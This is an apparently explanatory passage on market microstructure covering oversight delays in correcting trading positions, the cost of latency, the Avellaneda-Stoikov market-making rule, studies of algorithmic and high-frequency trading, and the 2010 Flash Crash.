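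The outcome depends only on k multiplied by τ. According to *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020), the excess can shrink to zero without overshooting if kτ is at most 1/e (about 0.37). Between 0.37 and π/2 (about 1.57), the excess swings back and forth past zero by smaller and smaller amounts, and above 1.57 the swings grow.

Both limits come from trying solutions of the form x = e^(λt). Substituting this into the equation gives λ = −k·e^(−λτ). For the excess to decay smoothly, λ must be a negative real number. With s = −λτ, the equation becomes kτ = s·e^(−s), and the right side is at most 1/e, at s = 1. For a larger kτ, every solution oscillates. At the upper limit, the swings neither shrink nor grow, so λ is purely imaginary, λ = ib. The real part of the equation then gives bτ = π/2 and the imaginary part gives b = k, so kτ = π/2. *Delayed control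 driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) uses the same method to find when roots start to sway as they grow.

In the first case, k is 0.5 per minute and the delay is 30 seconds, so kτ is 0.25. The excess falls from $100 million to $75 million after 30 seconds, $53 million after one minute and $26 million after two. After four minutes about $6 million remains, and the position never turns negative.

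With a delay of four minutes, kτ is 2. The supervisor sells $50 million a minute, and the excess reaches zero after two minutes, but her screen still shows the position as it was before she started, so she keeps selling. After four minutes the firm has sold $100 million more than it should have. Her screen only then begins to show progress, and she slows down. After six minutes she sees a zero and stops. By then the firm is short $150 million, meaning it owes shares it will have to buy. She then starts buying and overshoots, reaching an excess of about $208 million at 13 and a half minutes. Each swing is nearly 40% larger than the last.

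At k = 0.5 a minute, the correction overshoots once the delay passes 44 seconds, and the swings grow once it passes about three minutes and eight seconds. A slower supervisor can avoid overshooting by correcting more gently. With a delay of four minutes, she can sell at most about 9% of the displayed excess per minute. With a delay of 45 minutes, she can sell at most 0.8% per minute, and the correction would take hours.

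The model leaves out a good deal. A competent trader subtracts the orders she has already sent from the figure on her screen, which would prevent the overshoot in this example. People also tend to act in steps and can stop when something looks wrong, and real delays vary.

Overshooting is more plausible when several traders correct the same error without seeing each other's orders. Suppose x is the gap between a share's price and its fair value, and ten firms each trade against the gap at k = 0.05 a minute, with a four-minute delay. One firm acting alone has a kτ of 0.2 and would close the gap smoothly. Together the firms have a k of 0.5 and a kτ of 2, so the price swings more and more widely.

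The model also assumes that x stays constant unless someone changes it, but a falling price may keep falling because the fall causes more selling. Balancing a stick upright is a closer comparison, because a stick that starts to tip keeps tipping. *Virtual stick balancing* gives a critical delay for this task, which works out at about 0.37 seconds for a one-metre stick. With a longer delay, the standard method of correcting for the stick's angle and speed fails however gently or firmly the person applies it. Nobody has shown that falling markets have such a threshold, but if they do, a slow supervisor could not make up for the delay by being cautious.

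### The price of half a second

Delay costs money even when nothing has gone wrong. In *The Cost of Latency in High-Frequency Trading*, Moallemi and Sağlam (2013) calculated how much a trader loses because orders take time to reach the market.

In their model, a trader must sell one share within a short period, such as ten seconds, and cares only about the average price. The trader can sell at once at the best buying price, or post an offer to sell at a higher price and wait for an impatient buyer. These buyers arrive at random, and each will pay up to one spread above the best buying price. With no delay, the best plan is to keep the offer one spread above the best buying price and move it whenever that price moves.

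With a delay, the price moves before the offer reaches the market. If it falls, the offer is now too expensive and the next buyer ignores it, which would happen about half the time. The trader therefore asks for a little less to be safer, and gives up part of the spread. For short delays, the loss as a share of what the trader would have earned without any delay is approximately

(σ√Δt / δ) × √(ln(δ² / (2πσ²Δt)))

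where Δt is the delay, δ is the spread and σ is the volatility in dollars. The first part is the exposure formula again, this time divided by the spread, so delay matters most for shares with volatile prices or narrow spreads.

On 4 January 2010, Goldman Sachs shares had an average spread of 5.8 cents and a daily volatility of $1.92. With a delay of half a second, the first part is 0.15 and the second is 1.4, and multiplying them gives a loss to the trader of about 21%. Cutting the delay to five milliseconds reduces the loss to about 5%.

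Moallemi and Sağlam then applied the formula to New York Stock Exchange shares from June 1995 to December 2005, using existing daily estimates of volatility and spread for an average of 653 stocks a day. They set the delay at half a second, to represent a very fast human trader. The median loss rose from about 5% to about 14% over the decade. An important reason was that spreads narrowed as the exchange cut the smallest allowed price step from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth in 1997 and to a cent in 2001. The loss from the same half-second delay therefore became a larger share of the spread.

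Cutting the delay to under one millisecond was worth about 0.15 to 0.25 cents a share for the quarter of stocks where delay mattered most, assuming a one-cent spread. That would matter to a hedge fund that paid 0.07 cents a share for market access, but not to a small investor who paid a broker ten cents a share.

These figures assume one trader whose competitors do not react, and they leave out adverse selection, the loss from trading with someone who knows more or reacts sooner. *Limit Order Strategic Placement with Adverse Selection Risk* (2016) includes adverse selection and finds that delay costs more the more sensitive a trader is to that risk. Knowing that a wave of selling is coming is worth less to a trader who cannot cancel an order in time. *The effect of latency on optimal order execution policy* (Ma, Saggese and Smith, 2025) adds that the price may move so far during the delay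 that an offer meant to wait trades on arrival, which costs the trader more. Neither model covers the races between fast traders to hit stale quotes.

The formula also works only for very short delays. With the Goldman Sachs figures, it gives no result beyond about three and a half seconds, so it cannot price an oversight delay of five or 45 minutes.

### When waiting pays

Waiting is sometimes better because part of a price move may reverse. When a large seller pushes the price down without any news about the company, new buyers tend to arrive once the selling stops. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) used Tokyo records that identify individual traders and found that the impact of a single order fades with the inverse square root of time. Under that rule, the remaining impact halves each time the elapsed time quadruples, so most of the recovery comes early.

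Suppose a fund's urgent selling pushes a share down by 60 basis points in a minute. A market maker buys $20 million of the shares on the way down, at an average of 30 basis points below the starting price. At the bottom, it has lost $60,000 on paper. A supervisor who panics and sells everything at that price makes the loss permanent, and her selling lowers the price further. If she waits ten minutes and the price recovers 40 of the 60 basis points, the market maker has a profit of $20,000, a gain of $80,000 over selling at the bottom. The fixed-position formula puts the standard deviation of the result of waiting at about $40,000, half of that potential gain.

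In this example, whether the price recovers depends on why it fell. If the fund was selling because it knew of bad news, the price may not recover and could fall further. She has to judge why the fund was selling, often with little information in the first minute. She also has to be able to hold the position until the price recovers, and a firm that trades with borrowed money may have to sell before then.

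A firm whose own program moved the price loses money when the move reverses. If a faulty agent has bought heavily and pushed the price up, the price will tend to fall back after it stops, and the firm's apparent profit on its early purchases will disappear. Even so, the firm may do better by selling gradually. Almgren and Chriss show that selling everything at once is expensive but predictable, while selling in equal parts over a longer period costs less on average but carries more risk. Suppose an immediate sale of $100 million would cost 40 basis points and an even sale over 45 minutes would cost 10. The slower sale saves $300,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about $250,000. A firm that could not survive an unusually bad outcome might reasonably pay the extra to sell at once.

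## What fast autonomous liquidity providers gain

Market makers lose money when they are slow to change their quotes, so they have automated nearly everything they do between one trade and the next.

### A market maker's cycle

A market-making agent repeats six steps throughout the day:

1. It reads the latest prices, both of the share itself and of related assets such as index futures.
2. It estimates what the share is worth now and how volatile the price is.
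3. It sends two quotes, a buying price below its estimate and a selling price above it.
4. It waits for another trader to accept one of them.
5. It shifts both prices down or up to bring its inventory back towards zero.
6. It cancels the old quotes and sends new ones.

Milliseconds matter mainly when the agent reads prices and cancels quotes. A volatility estimate a few seconds old is usually still useful, but a quote that old may be badly wrong.

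Suppose the agent offers to buy 1,000 shares at $9.99 and to sell 1,000 at $10.01. A jump in index futures then makes each share worth $10.05. The agent loses nothing if it cancels its selling offer in time, but if a faster trader accepts the offer first, the agent sells shares worth $10.05 for $10.01 and loses $40. On an ordinary trade it earns one cent a share, the distance between its quote and the midpoint, so it needs four ordinary trades of the same size to make up the loss.

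This loss determines how narrow the spread can be. Let p be the fraction of trades that hit a stale quote, J the size of the jump and h half the spread. The agent earns h on an ordinary trade and loses J − h on a stale one, so it breaks even when (1−p)h = p(J−h), or h = pJ. With five-cent jumps and one trade in five hitting a stale quote, the agent needs a half-spread of one cent. If a faster connection cuts that to one trade in ten, half a cent is enough, and competition may force the agent to pass the saving on to other traders. But if the traders who target stale quotes also become faster, p rises again and the spread widens.

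### The Avellaneda and Stoikov rule

Quick cancelling does not remove the risk of holding shares while the price moves. Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, derived a rule for setting quotes with that risk in mind. The agent first works out a reservation price, which is what the share is worth to it given what it already holds:

s − qγσ²(T−t)

It then places its two quotes at equal distances on either side of that price, with a total spread of

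γσ²(T−t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/κ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the market's midpoint.
- q is the agent's inventory in shares, which is negative if it has sold shares it does not own.
- γ (gamma) is its aversion to risk. A higher γ means that it gives up more expected profit to avoid uncertainty.
- σ (sigma) is volatility, here the standard deviation in dollars of the price change over one unit of time.
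- T−t is the time left until the agent stops trading and values its holdings.
- κ (kappa) measures how quickly the agent loses trades as it moves a quote away from the midpoint.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

With a midpoint of $100, an inventory of five shares, γ = 0.1, σ = 2, κ = 1.5 and one unit of time left, the reservation price is 100 − 5 × 0.1 × 4 × 1, or $98. The spread is 0.40 + 1.29, or about $1.69, so the agent offers to buy at $97.15 and sell at $98.85.

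In the model, the $98 comes from a risk penalty of γq²σ²(T−t)/2 for holding q shares, which is $3.20 for four shares, $5.00 for five and $7.20 for six. Buying a sixth share would add $2.20 to the penalty, so the agent would pay only $97.80 for it. Selling one of the five would remove $1.80, so the agent would accept $98.20. The reservation price is the average of these two prices, and the 40-cent gap between them is the γσ²(T−t) term in the spread.

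The other $1.29 is the agent's profit margin. Avellaneda and Stoikov assume that trades arrive at a rate proportional to e^(−κδ), where δ is the distance between a quote and the midpoint. With κ = 1.5, moving a quote one dollar further away loses 78% of its trades. An agent that ignored risk would set each quote 1/κ, or about 67 cents, from the midpoint, because that maximizes profit per trade times the number of trades. Risk aversion reduces this distance to about 65 cents.

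The table applies the rule to several positions, including volatility twice as high.

| Inventory | σ | Reservation price | Spread | Buys at | Sells at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 shares | 2 | $100.00 | $1.69 | $99.15 | $100.85 |
| 1 share | 2 | $99.60 | $1.69 | $98.75 | $100.45 |
| 5 shares | 2 | $98.00 | $1.69 | $97.15 | $98.85 |
| 0 shares | 4 | $100.00 | $2.89 | $98.55 | $101.45 |
| 5 shares | 4 | $92.00 | $2.89 | $90.55 | $93.45 |

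In a calm market, an agent with no inventory that buys one share lowers both quotes by 40 cents and is still willing to buy another. When volatility doubles, an agent with no inventory widens its spread but keeps its quotes centred on the midpoint. An agent that already holds five shares also lowers its quotes sharply. Its inventory adjustment grows with the square of volatility, so its reservation price falls from $2 to $8 below the midpoint. It almost stops buying, because its buying price is only $90.55, and its selling price of $93.45 is well below the market. In a real order book, an offer that low would trade at once with the best available buyer.

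If volatility has doubled because the price is falling, the agent is now selling into the decline, even though its rule has not changed and it has not malfunctioned. The agents that bought early in the decline sell most aggressively, which is one reason liquidity can vanish under stress.

The adjustment in this example is exaggerated. Avellaneda and Stoikov's formula is an approximation for small inventories, and a less cautious agent reacts much less. With γ = 0.01, the reservation price at the higher volatility is $99.20, which is still four times as far from the midpoint as at the lower volatility.

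Managing inventory this way costs little in an ordinary market. Avellaneda and Stoikov simulated 1,000 trading periods with γ = 0.1 and the lower volatility, and compared their rule with an agent that used the same average spread but always centred it on the midpoint. Their agent earned 65.0 on average and the other 68.4, but the standard deviation of its profit was 6.6 instead of 12.7, and that of its final inventory was 2.9 shares instead of 8.4. Giving up 5% of the profit therefore cut its variability by about half. The trade-off was much worse with γ = 1, where their agent earned 31.4 on average and the other 44.0.

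The model is still a standard reference for newer designs, including those in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but it leaves out much of what happens on an exchange. *Market Making under a Weakly Consistent Limit Order Book Model* (2019) points out that the model has no minimum price step, no queue of earlier orders at the same price, no order sizes and no fees. It also has no cap on inventory. *Dealing with the Inventory Risk. A solution to the market making problem* (2011) adds limits, and in *Logarithmic regret in the ergodic Avellaneda-Stoikov market making model* (2024) the agent stops posting buy orders when it reaches its upper limit. A cap protects the firm, but it also makes the agent stop buying abruptly after enough people have sold to it.

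The model has no delay either. The agent can change its quotes continuously at no cost, and nobody trading with it knows where the price is about to go. It therefore never suffers the $40 loss in the earlier example, and the spread it calculates doesn't cover such losses. Researchers have had to study real markets to learn what speed is worth.

### When software replaced typing

Some of the best evidence that automation helps ordinary traders comes from a change at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) in 2003. Each NYSE share had a specialist, a trader whom the exchange appointed to manage the share's order book and act as its market maker. Before the change, the specialist's clerks typed in the best buying and selling prices by hand all day and barely kept up. If a new order improved the best price and nobody had published it after 30 seconds, software did so, which meant that the price everyone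 else saw could be half a minute old.

The exchange then introduced "autoquote", software that published the new best price whenever the order book changed. It began with six large stocks on 29 January 2003, added more than 200 over the next two months, and switched over the rest on 27 May. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) compared stocks that already had autoquote with stocks still waiting for it, so that events affecting the whole market on a given day would not distort the result. The sample covered 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003.

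Trading programs benefited most from fresher prices, and electronic messages in the most active stocks rose by about 50%. In the largest fifth of companies, the quoted half-spread narrowed by 0.50 basis points, from a typical level of about five. The effective half-spread, the distance between the price a trader pays and the midpoint, narrowed by 0.17 basis points, which saves $1.70 on a $100,000 trade. It narrowed slightly more in the next two fifths, by 0.21 and 0.23 basis points.

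Hendershott and colleagues calculated that, for the largest companies, a given increase in algorithmic trading cut the quoted spread by about 10% and depth, the amount traders could buy or sell at the best price, by about 4%. The spread may have narrowed only because the offers were smaller. But someone with a large order would still pay a 10% narrower spread on 96% of it, and would lose overall only if the spread on the remaining 4% were more than three times as wide. The researchers thought it much more likely that the remainder would trade at a price about one cent worse.

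Market makers earned more as algorithmic trading increased. Hendershott and colleagues had expected spreads to narrow because competition between computers and specialists would reduce those earnings. For each unit increase in their measure of algorithmic trading, market makers' average loss to better-informed traders fell by 0.53 basis points. Market makers kept 0.35 of that, and other traders received the remaining 0.18 through narrower spreads.

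A small model shows how both sides could gain. Suppose a share is worth $100.00 and its value moves up or down by three cents, twice. A person who cannot follow every move has to allow for both moves going the same way, so they offer to buy at $99.94 and sell at $100.06. An investor who would accept a price at most two cents worse than the share's true value trades only if both moves go the same way, which happens half the time.

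The model then adds an algorithm that sees the first move for free. If the value rises to $100.03, the algorithm offers to buy at $99.98, and the gap between the best prices shrinks from 12 cents to 8. If the value then drops back to $100.00, an investor in a hurry sells to the algorithm at $99.98, and the algorithm makes 2 cents. Without the algorithm, that investor would have found no acceptable buyer. The algorithm keeps the profit because the model has no competing algorithms. That assumption may have been roughly true in 2003, when good algorithms were new and took time to build.

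The exchange favoured large, active companies whose specialists welcomed new technology, rather than choosing the early stocks at random, although those stocks did not differ noticeably in other ways. For the smallest companies, the study found no reliable effect, possibly because nearly all of them switched on the same day, which left little to compare. The specialists continued to handle most trades by hand. The study therefore measures what happened when software took over one repetitive task from people who could not keep up with it, and it cannot show whether going from one millisecond to one microsecond brings any further benefit.

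Other evidence suggests that the largest benefits came early. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill reviewed studies of trading costs and noted that most of the decline in costs seemed to date from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. Since then, traders' reaction times have fallen from milliseconds to microseconds and even nanoseconds.

### Trading against temporary price errors

A fast trader can also make prices more accurate. When a large sale pushes down a share's price without any news about the company, the drop is a temporary error. A trader who recognises it can buy the share, which helps the price recover sooner.

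Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, tested whether high-frequency traders do this, using records from the US exchange NASDAQ for 120 stocks in 2008 and 2009. The records showed whether each side of a trade was one of 26 high-frequency firms, and which side had accepted the other's posted price. The researchers then used a statistical model to separate each price movement into a permanent part, which they treated as new information, and a temporary part, treated as error.

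Overall, high-frequency traders bought when the price was temporarily too low and sold when it was temporarily too high, on the most volatile days as well as on average. They also traded in the direction of permanent price changes, buying just before rises and selling just before falls. Their trades predicted price changes over the next three or four seconds at most.

Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency firms corrected price errors by accepting other traders' quotes, not by market making. The firms' own resting quotes tended to lose money on later price moves because better-informed traders traded against them. The spread and the exchange's payments for posting quotes more than covered these losses. So the study is good evidence that fast traders make prices more accurate, but weaker evidence that fast market makers hold prices steady by absorbing sales.

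High-frequency traders made prices more accurate, but at a cost to other traders. When a high-frequency trader buys a second before good news reaches everyone else, whoever sold to it misses the profit. The data left out the trading desks of large banks such as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, because NASDAQ could not separate their fast trading from their other business. The results also do not measure how much worse prices would have been without the fast traders, because nobody knows how the remaining traders would have behaved.

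Two studies that Brogaard and colleagues cite come closer to answering that question because they examine changes that made fast trading more or less attractive. Malinova, Park and Riordan studied a change in an exchange's message fees that led high-frequency traders to cut their activity sharply. Spreads widened, and trading became more expensive for small investors and others. Hagströmer and Norden used changes in the minimum price step in Stockholm and concluded that high-frequency traders reduced price swings within the day. These results support the view that fast traders usually help, but a finding about a whole volatile day can obscure a few minutes in which market makers stopped buying.

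### Races for stale quotes

When index futures jump, many firms see the change at almost the same moment. Some try to cancel their outdated quotes for related shares while others try to trade against those quotes. An exchange processes messages one at a time, so one firm has to come first even if all of them react at the same speed. A firm's gain from speed depends only on being faster than the others. If two rivals each become ten microseconds faster, the outcome is the same, but both have paid for the equipment.

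These races were hard to measure because an ordinary record of the order book shows only the winner, not the traders who tried to buy at a stale price and arrived too late. Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, solved this by using the London Stock Exchange’s complete message records, which include failed attempts. The Financial Conduct Authority, where two of the three worked, used its legal powers to get the data. The records contained about 2.2 billion messages for the 350 largest UK-listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price at nearly the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

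For a typical company in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest, there were 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next participant by five to ten microseconds. A supervisor who needs 30 seconds to respond would be at least three million times slower. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the first losing one, because the exchange's computers take a slightly unpredictable time to handle each message.

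The races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these companies, although each was worth only about £2 on average. The winner lost money in about a fifth of them when Aquilina and colleagues valued the trade one second later. Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the trading against stale quotes but had posted only 42% of those quotes, which means much of the money came from other firms that were too slow to cancel.

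Market makers recover these losses by charging everyone a wider spread. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading volume, or 0.53 basis points of volume outside races. The average effective spread was just over three basis points, so they calculated that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of liquidity by about 17%. An exchange could eliminate them by grouping orders into frequent batch auctions instead of processing them one by one.

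Half a basis point is about 50 pence on a small investor's £10,000 trade, and £500,000 a year for a fund that trades £10 billion a year. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at about £60 million a year in UK shares and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

The global figure is the least certain, since it extends nine weeks of data from one exchange to every stock market. It ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages had to be to count as a race. With a window of up to three milliseconds, races made up 44% of FTSE 100 volume instead of 22%. The 17% saving assumes that market makers would pass all of it on to their customers, but after autoquote they kept about two-thirds of a similar saving.

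This is consistent with the evidence from 2003. Replacing typed prices with automatic ones removed delays of many seconds and reduced market makers' losses to better-informed traders. Once all the main firms had fast machines, much of the remaining benefit of speed came at other traders' expense. A market maker still has good reason to become faster, because slower quotes would be the first to lose money, but the public may gain little from the improvement.

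### When people left the New York trading floor

Fast programs now do most of the trading, but the NYSE also kept a floor where brokers and market makers deal in person. The exchange's parent company announced on 18 March 2020 that it would close the floor after several employees tested positive for Covid-19, and reopened it on 26 May with fewer traders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). The exchange ran electronically while the floor was closed.

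Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used the closure of the NYSE floor on 23 March to test whether the people on the floor still made a difference. Comparing NYSE stocks before and after that date would have mixed the effects of the closure with those of the early pandemic, so they compared the change in the affected stocks with the change in a control group over the same period. If spreads had widened by five basis points in the affected stocks and four in the control group, they would have attributed one basis point to the closure.

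Spreads widened and pricing errors grew in the affected stocks relative to the control group. The University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch teaches, put the increase in pricing errors at 2–6%. This is a small effect, since a typical error of one cent would have grown to between 1.02 and 1.06 cents. The comparison also depends on the pandemic affecting both groups of stocks in the same way, which is hard to guarantee in a month when some industries were shutting down and others were not.

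The floor reopened in two stages under different conditions, which let Ringgenberg and colleagues look for the cause. They concluded that people pass on information when they deal face to face. Roesch also said that clients could get better results by giving floor brokers some freedom in how to carry out an order. Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* reported in May 2020 that the NYSE had reached a similar conclusion in its own study. The NYSE's study found that floor traders narrowed spreads, especially at the close, and saved investors millions of dollars a day. The exchange advertises its floor as an advantage over its rivals, so the independent study deserves more weight.

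The results show that people still contributed something to trading that the programs had not fully replaced by 2020. The study did not test whether human oversight makes automated trading safer. The people who left the floor were traders and brokers, whose main job was not to watch for faulty programs. Trading firms could still supervise their own software from elsewhere during the closure, and spreads and pricing errors do not measure how quickly anyone noticed or stopped a malfunction.

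That contribution also differed from the work of the clerks in 2003, who copied prices from one system to another. The market improved when software took over that task. A broker with a large order to sell can spend an hour looking for possible buyers, and a delay of a few seconds makes little difference. Neither job resembles that of a supervisor who has to decide within a minute whether a market-making program is selling because its rule is working or because something has gone wrong.

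## When liquidity providers stop absorbing a price move

A market maker can keep buying as a price falls only until it holds as much as its owner allows. It then stops buying and may start to sell. When many market makers reach their limits at the same time, an ordinary large sale can turn into a crash.

### From buying to selling

In this invented example, a fund sells 500 shares of a company every second. Other investors buy 200 of them, and ten market-making agents buy the remaining 300. Each agent has an inventory limit of 1,000 shares, so together they can hold 10,000 and reach that limit after about 33 seconds.

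| Stage | Fund | Other investors | Market makers | Shares per second with no buyer at the current price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 33 seconds | Sells 500 | Buy 200 | Buy 300 | 0 |
| Limits reached | Sells 500 | Buy 200 | Stop buying | 300 |
| Agents cut their inventory | Sells 500 | Buy 200 | Sell 200 | 500 |

The fund sells at the same pace throughout. The agents are counter-cyclical while they buy, neutral when they stop, and pro-cyclical once they start selling while the price is still falling. They then compete with the fund for the few buyers left.

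Each sale also moves the price further, because the agents' own buy orders are gone. Suppose buy orders had totaled 300 shares at each one-cent step, 240 of them from the agents. A sale of 600 shares would have used up two steps. Without the agents' orders, only 60 shares remain at each step, so the same sale uses up ten.

Real agents rarely wait for a hard limit. Under the Avellaneda and Stoikov rule, an agent lowers its quotes as its inventory and the volatility rise, so it may start selling well before it reaches its limit. Many firms also program their agents to cancel all quotes after a loss or price change of a set size. An agent that only cancels its quotes makes the market thinner, while one that sells also adds to the pressure on the price. Some of the best studies of crashes rely on records of completed trades, which include the sales but not the cancelled quotes, and this limits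 what the studies can establish.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000. Investors could also trade the index through SPY, a fund whose shares trade on stock exchanges.

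| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 p.m. | Worries about European government debt have pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5%. Resting buy orders in the E-mini have shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000. The E-mini falls about 3%. |
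| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%, and resting buy orders shrink to about $58 million. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise. |
| 2:51 | The fund group's program finishes selling while prices are rising fast. |
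| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

The fund group had made a sale of this size before, using manual orders and several programs that took account of price and time. That sale took more than five hours to reach 75,000 contracts. This time the group chose a program that aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume regardless of price, and the sale took about 20 minutes.

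Tying the selling to volume created a feedback loop. Suppose 50,000 contracts trade in one minute and the program sells 4,500 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass contracts among themselves until volume doubles, the program sells 9,000, even though no new investor is buying. In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders accounted for about 49% of all trading, but their net purchases were close to zero.

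These traders could never have absorbed the sale. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records that identified every account trading the E-mini on 6 May and the three days before. They picked out accounts that traded often but held little, classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders, and called the rest market makers. Over the four days, the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers together never held more than 1,500. Between 2:32 and 2:45 on 6 May, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought, which was at least five times what the two groups together were willing to hold.

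Most of the difference went to traders who probably bought E-minis and sold shares at the same time. They could take larger positions because a gain on one side would roughly offset a loss on the other. But their trades also carried the selling from the futures market into the stock market.

The high-frequency traders turned from buying to selling at about 2:41, while the slower market makers kept what they had bought until after the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues found little sign that the fast programs had switched to some kind of crisis behaviour. On the three earlier days, the fast traders tended to trade in the same direction as price moves from the last few seconds, and against moves about ten seconds old. That pattern barely changed as the price collapsed, whereas the slower market makers' pattern did.

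The fast traders made about a third of all purchases in which the buyer accepted someone else's posted selling price, but 58% of those made just before the price rose. They were taking the last contracts at the old price, much like the races for stale quotes in London. An agent can do this profitably all day while holding few contracts, but during a large sale it passes contracts on within seconds to a market that has run out of buyers.

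A supervisor watching for unusual behaviour from one of these programs might therefore have seen none. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, use the Flash Crash to argue that automated systems can each work as designed and still destabilise a market together. However, the records contained trades but not unfilled orders, so they could not show how many quotes the fast traders cancelled. The price fall also lasted only about 13 minutes, so a statistical test could miss a real change in behaviour.

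### The five-second pause

The pause came from a safeguard that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) calls Stop Logic. The E-mini had a permitted price range of six index points (about half a percent) in either direction. If one forced sale threatened to set off others and carry the price outside that range, the exchange stopped matching orders. Traders could still send, change or cancel orders during the five-second pause. The exchange then set a new price with an auction, as it did at the start of each day.

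Nobody at the exchange had to decide to stop trading. The five-second pause gave buyers time to place orders without the price moving away from them, though it was far too short for anyone to diagnose a crash. The auction then matched orders together instead of filling each sale from whatever bids were left in the book. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause.

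The pause probably helped, because the price turned so soon afterwards, but this is a single case and nobody knows whether buyers would have arrived a few seconds later anyway. Their return mattered more than any easing of sales by the fund group. Its program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in less than six minutes after it, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising.

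### When people took over the decision

Many individual shares had their worst minutes after the E-mini had started to recover. Trading firms' own systems had detected the sudden fall and stopped automatically, so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation before restarting them.

Staff at these firms had to check whether the prices were real or a data error, how close they were to their loss limits, and whether their computers could handle the volume. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms widened their spreads, others offered to trade smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely. A few went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only some of the shares they usually traded.

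Large brokers made this worse. They normally fill many small investors' orders from their own holdings, but that afternoon they sent most of these orders to the exchanges, where few buyers were left. Some were stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a level the investor has chosen. In some shares, the only remaining buy orders were "stub quotes" as low as one cent, which market makers used to meet a formal duty to quote when they did not want to trade.

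Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from what those securities traded at around 2:40. Some were at a penny, and others at $100,000. But more than 98% of the roughly 2 billion shares traded were within 10% of their 2:40 prices. Prices returned to normal as people finished checking their data and systems, which took about 15 minutes.

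This oversight delay was unusual because the programs had already stopped, as a cautious risk manager would want, and the harm came from the missing buy orders while people worked out what to do. A rule of disconnecting first and investigating later protects the firm, as it would have protected Knight Capital. But if most of a market's liquidity providers follow it at the same time, other investors have nobody to trade with.

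### Competing explanations

In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". The official report still put the large sale at the start of the chain of events. The CME objected that the orders were a legitimate way to reduce risk and made up less than 9% of trading while the program ran. The exchange had an interest in defending its market, but its figures suggest that the sale would not have done so much damage without fragile conditions. Easley and colleagues, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found signs that market makers were trading with unusually well-informed investors hours before the crash, which would have made the market makers more likely to withdraw.

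Analysts also disagree about how the program sold. The data company Nanex argued that it never sent orders that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half its orders were market orders and half were limit orders, which specify a price. In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to placing such orders, but his plea does not establish how much they moved the price that day.

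*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) proposes that the links between markets broke. Suppose the E-mini trades at the equivalent of $110.00 while SPY trades at $110.20. An arbitrageur, a trader who profits from such gaps, buys the E-mini and sells SPY. The person selling the E-mini has in effect reached a buyer in the SPY market. Menkveld (2017) explains that if arbitrageurs stop, a large seller can reach only the buyers in one market, and there may be very few of them.

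Researchers found that price differences between markets became unusually wide before the steepest part of the fall. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, the E-mini also recovered more slowly than SPY once the link between the two markets returned, while the large seller was still pushing the E-mini's price down.

They call their evidence suggestive, which seems right. A wide gap could mean that arbitrageurs had left, or that they were still trading but could not keep up. Trading firms told the official investigators that they were still buying E-minis and selling SPY or shares in the minutes before the pause. The explanations may also apply to different minutes, since arbitrage could have spread the selling at 2:42 and failed at 2:45. All of the explanations depend on a large seller running out of buyers who were willing and able to hold what it sold, and none requires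 the fast traders to have behaved strangely.

### One falling share, or many

The Flash Crash happened on a single afternoon, but Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, looked for a general pattern in the records of firms that NASDAQ classed as high-frequency traders. They mainly studied ten-second price moves among the largest 0.1%.

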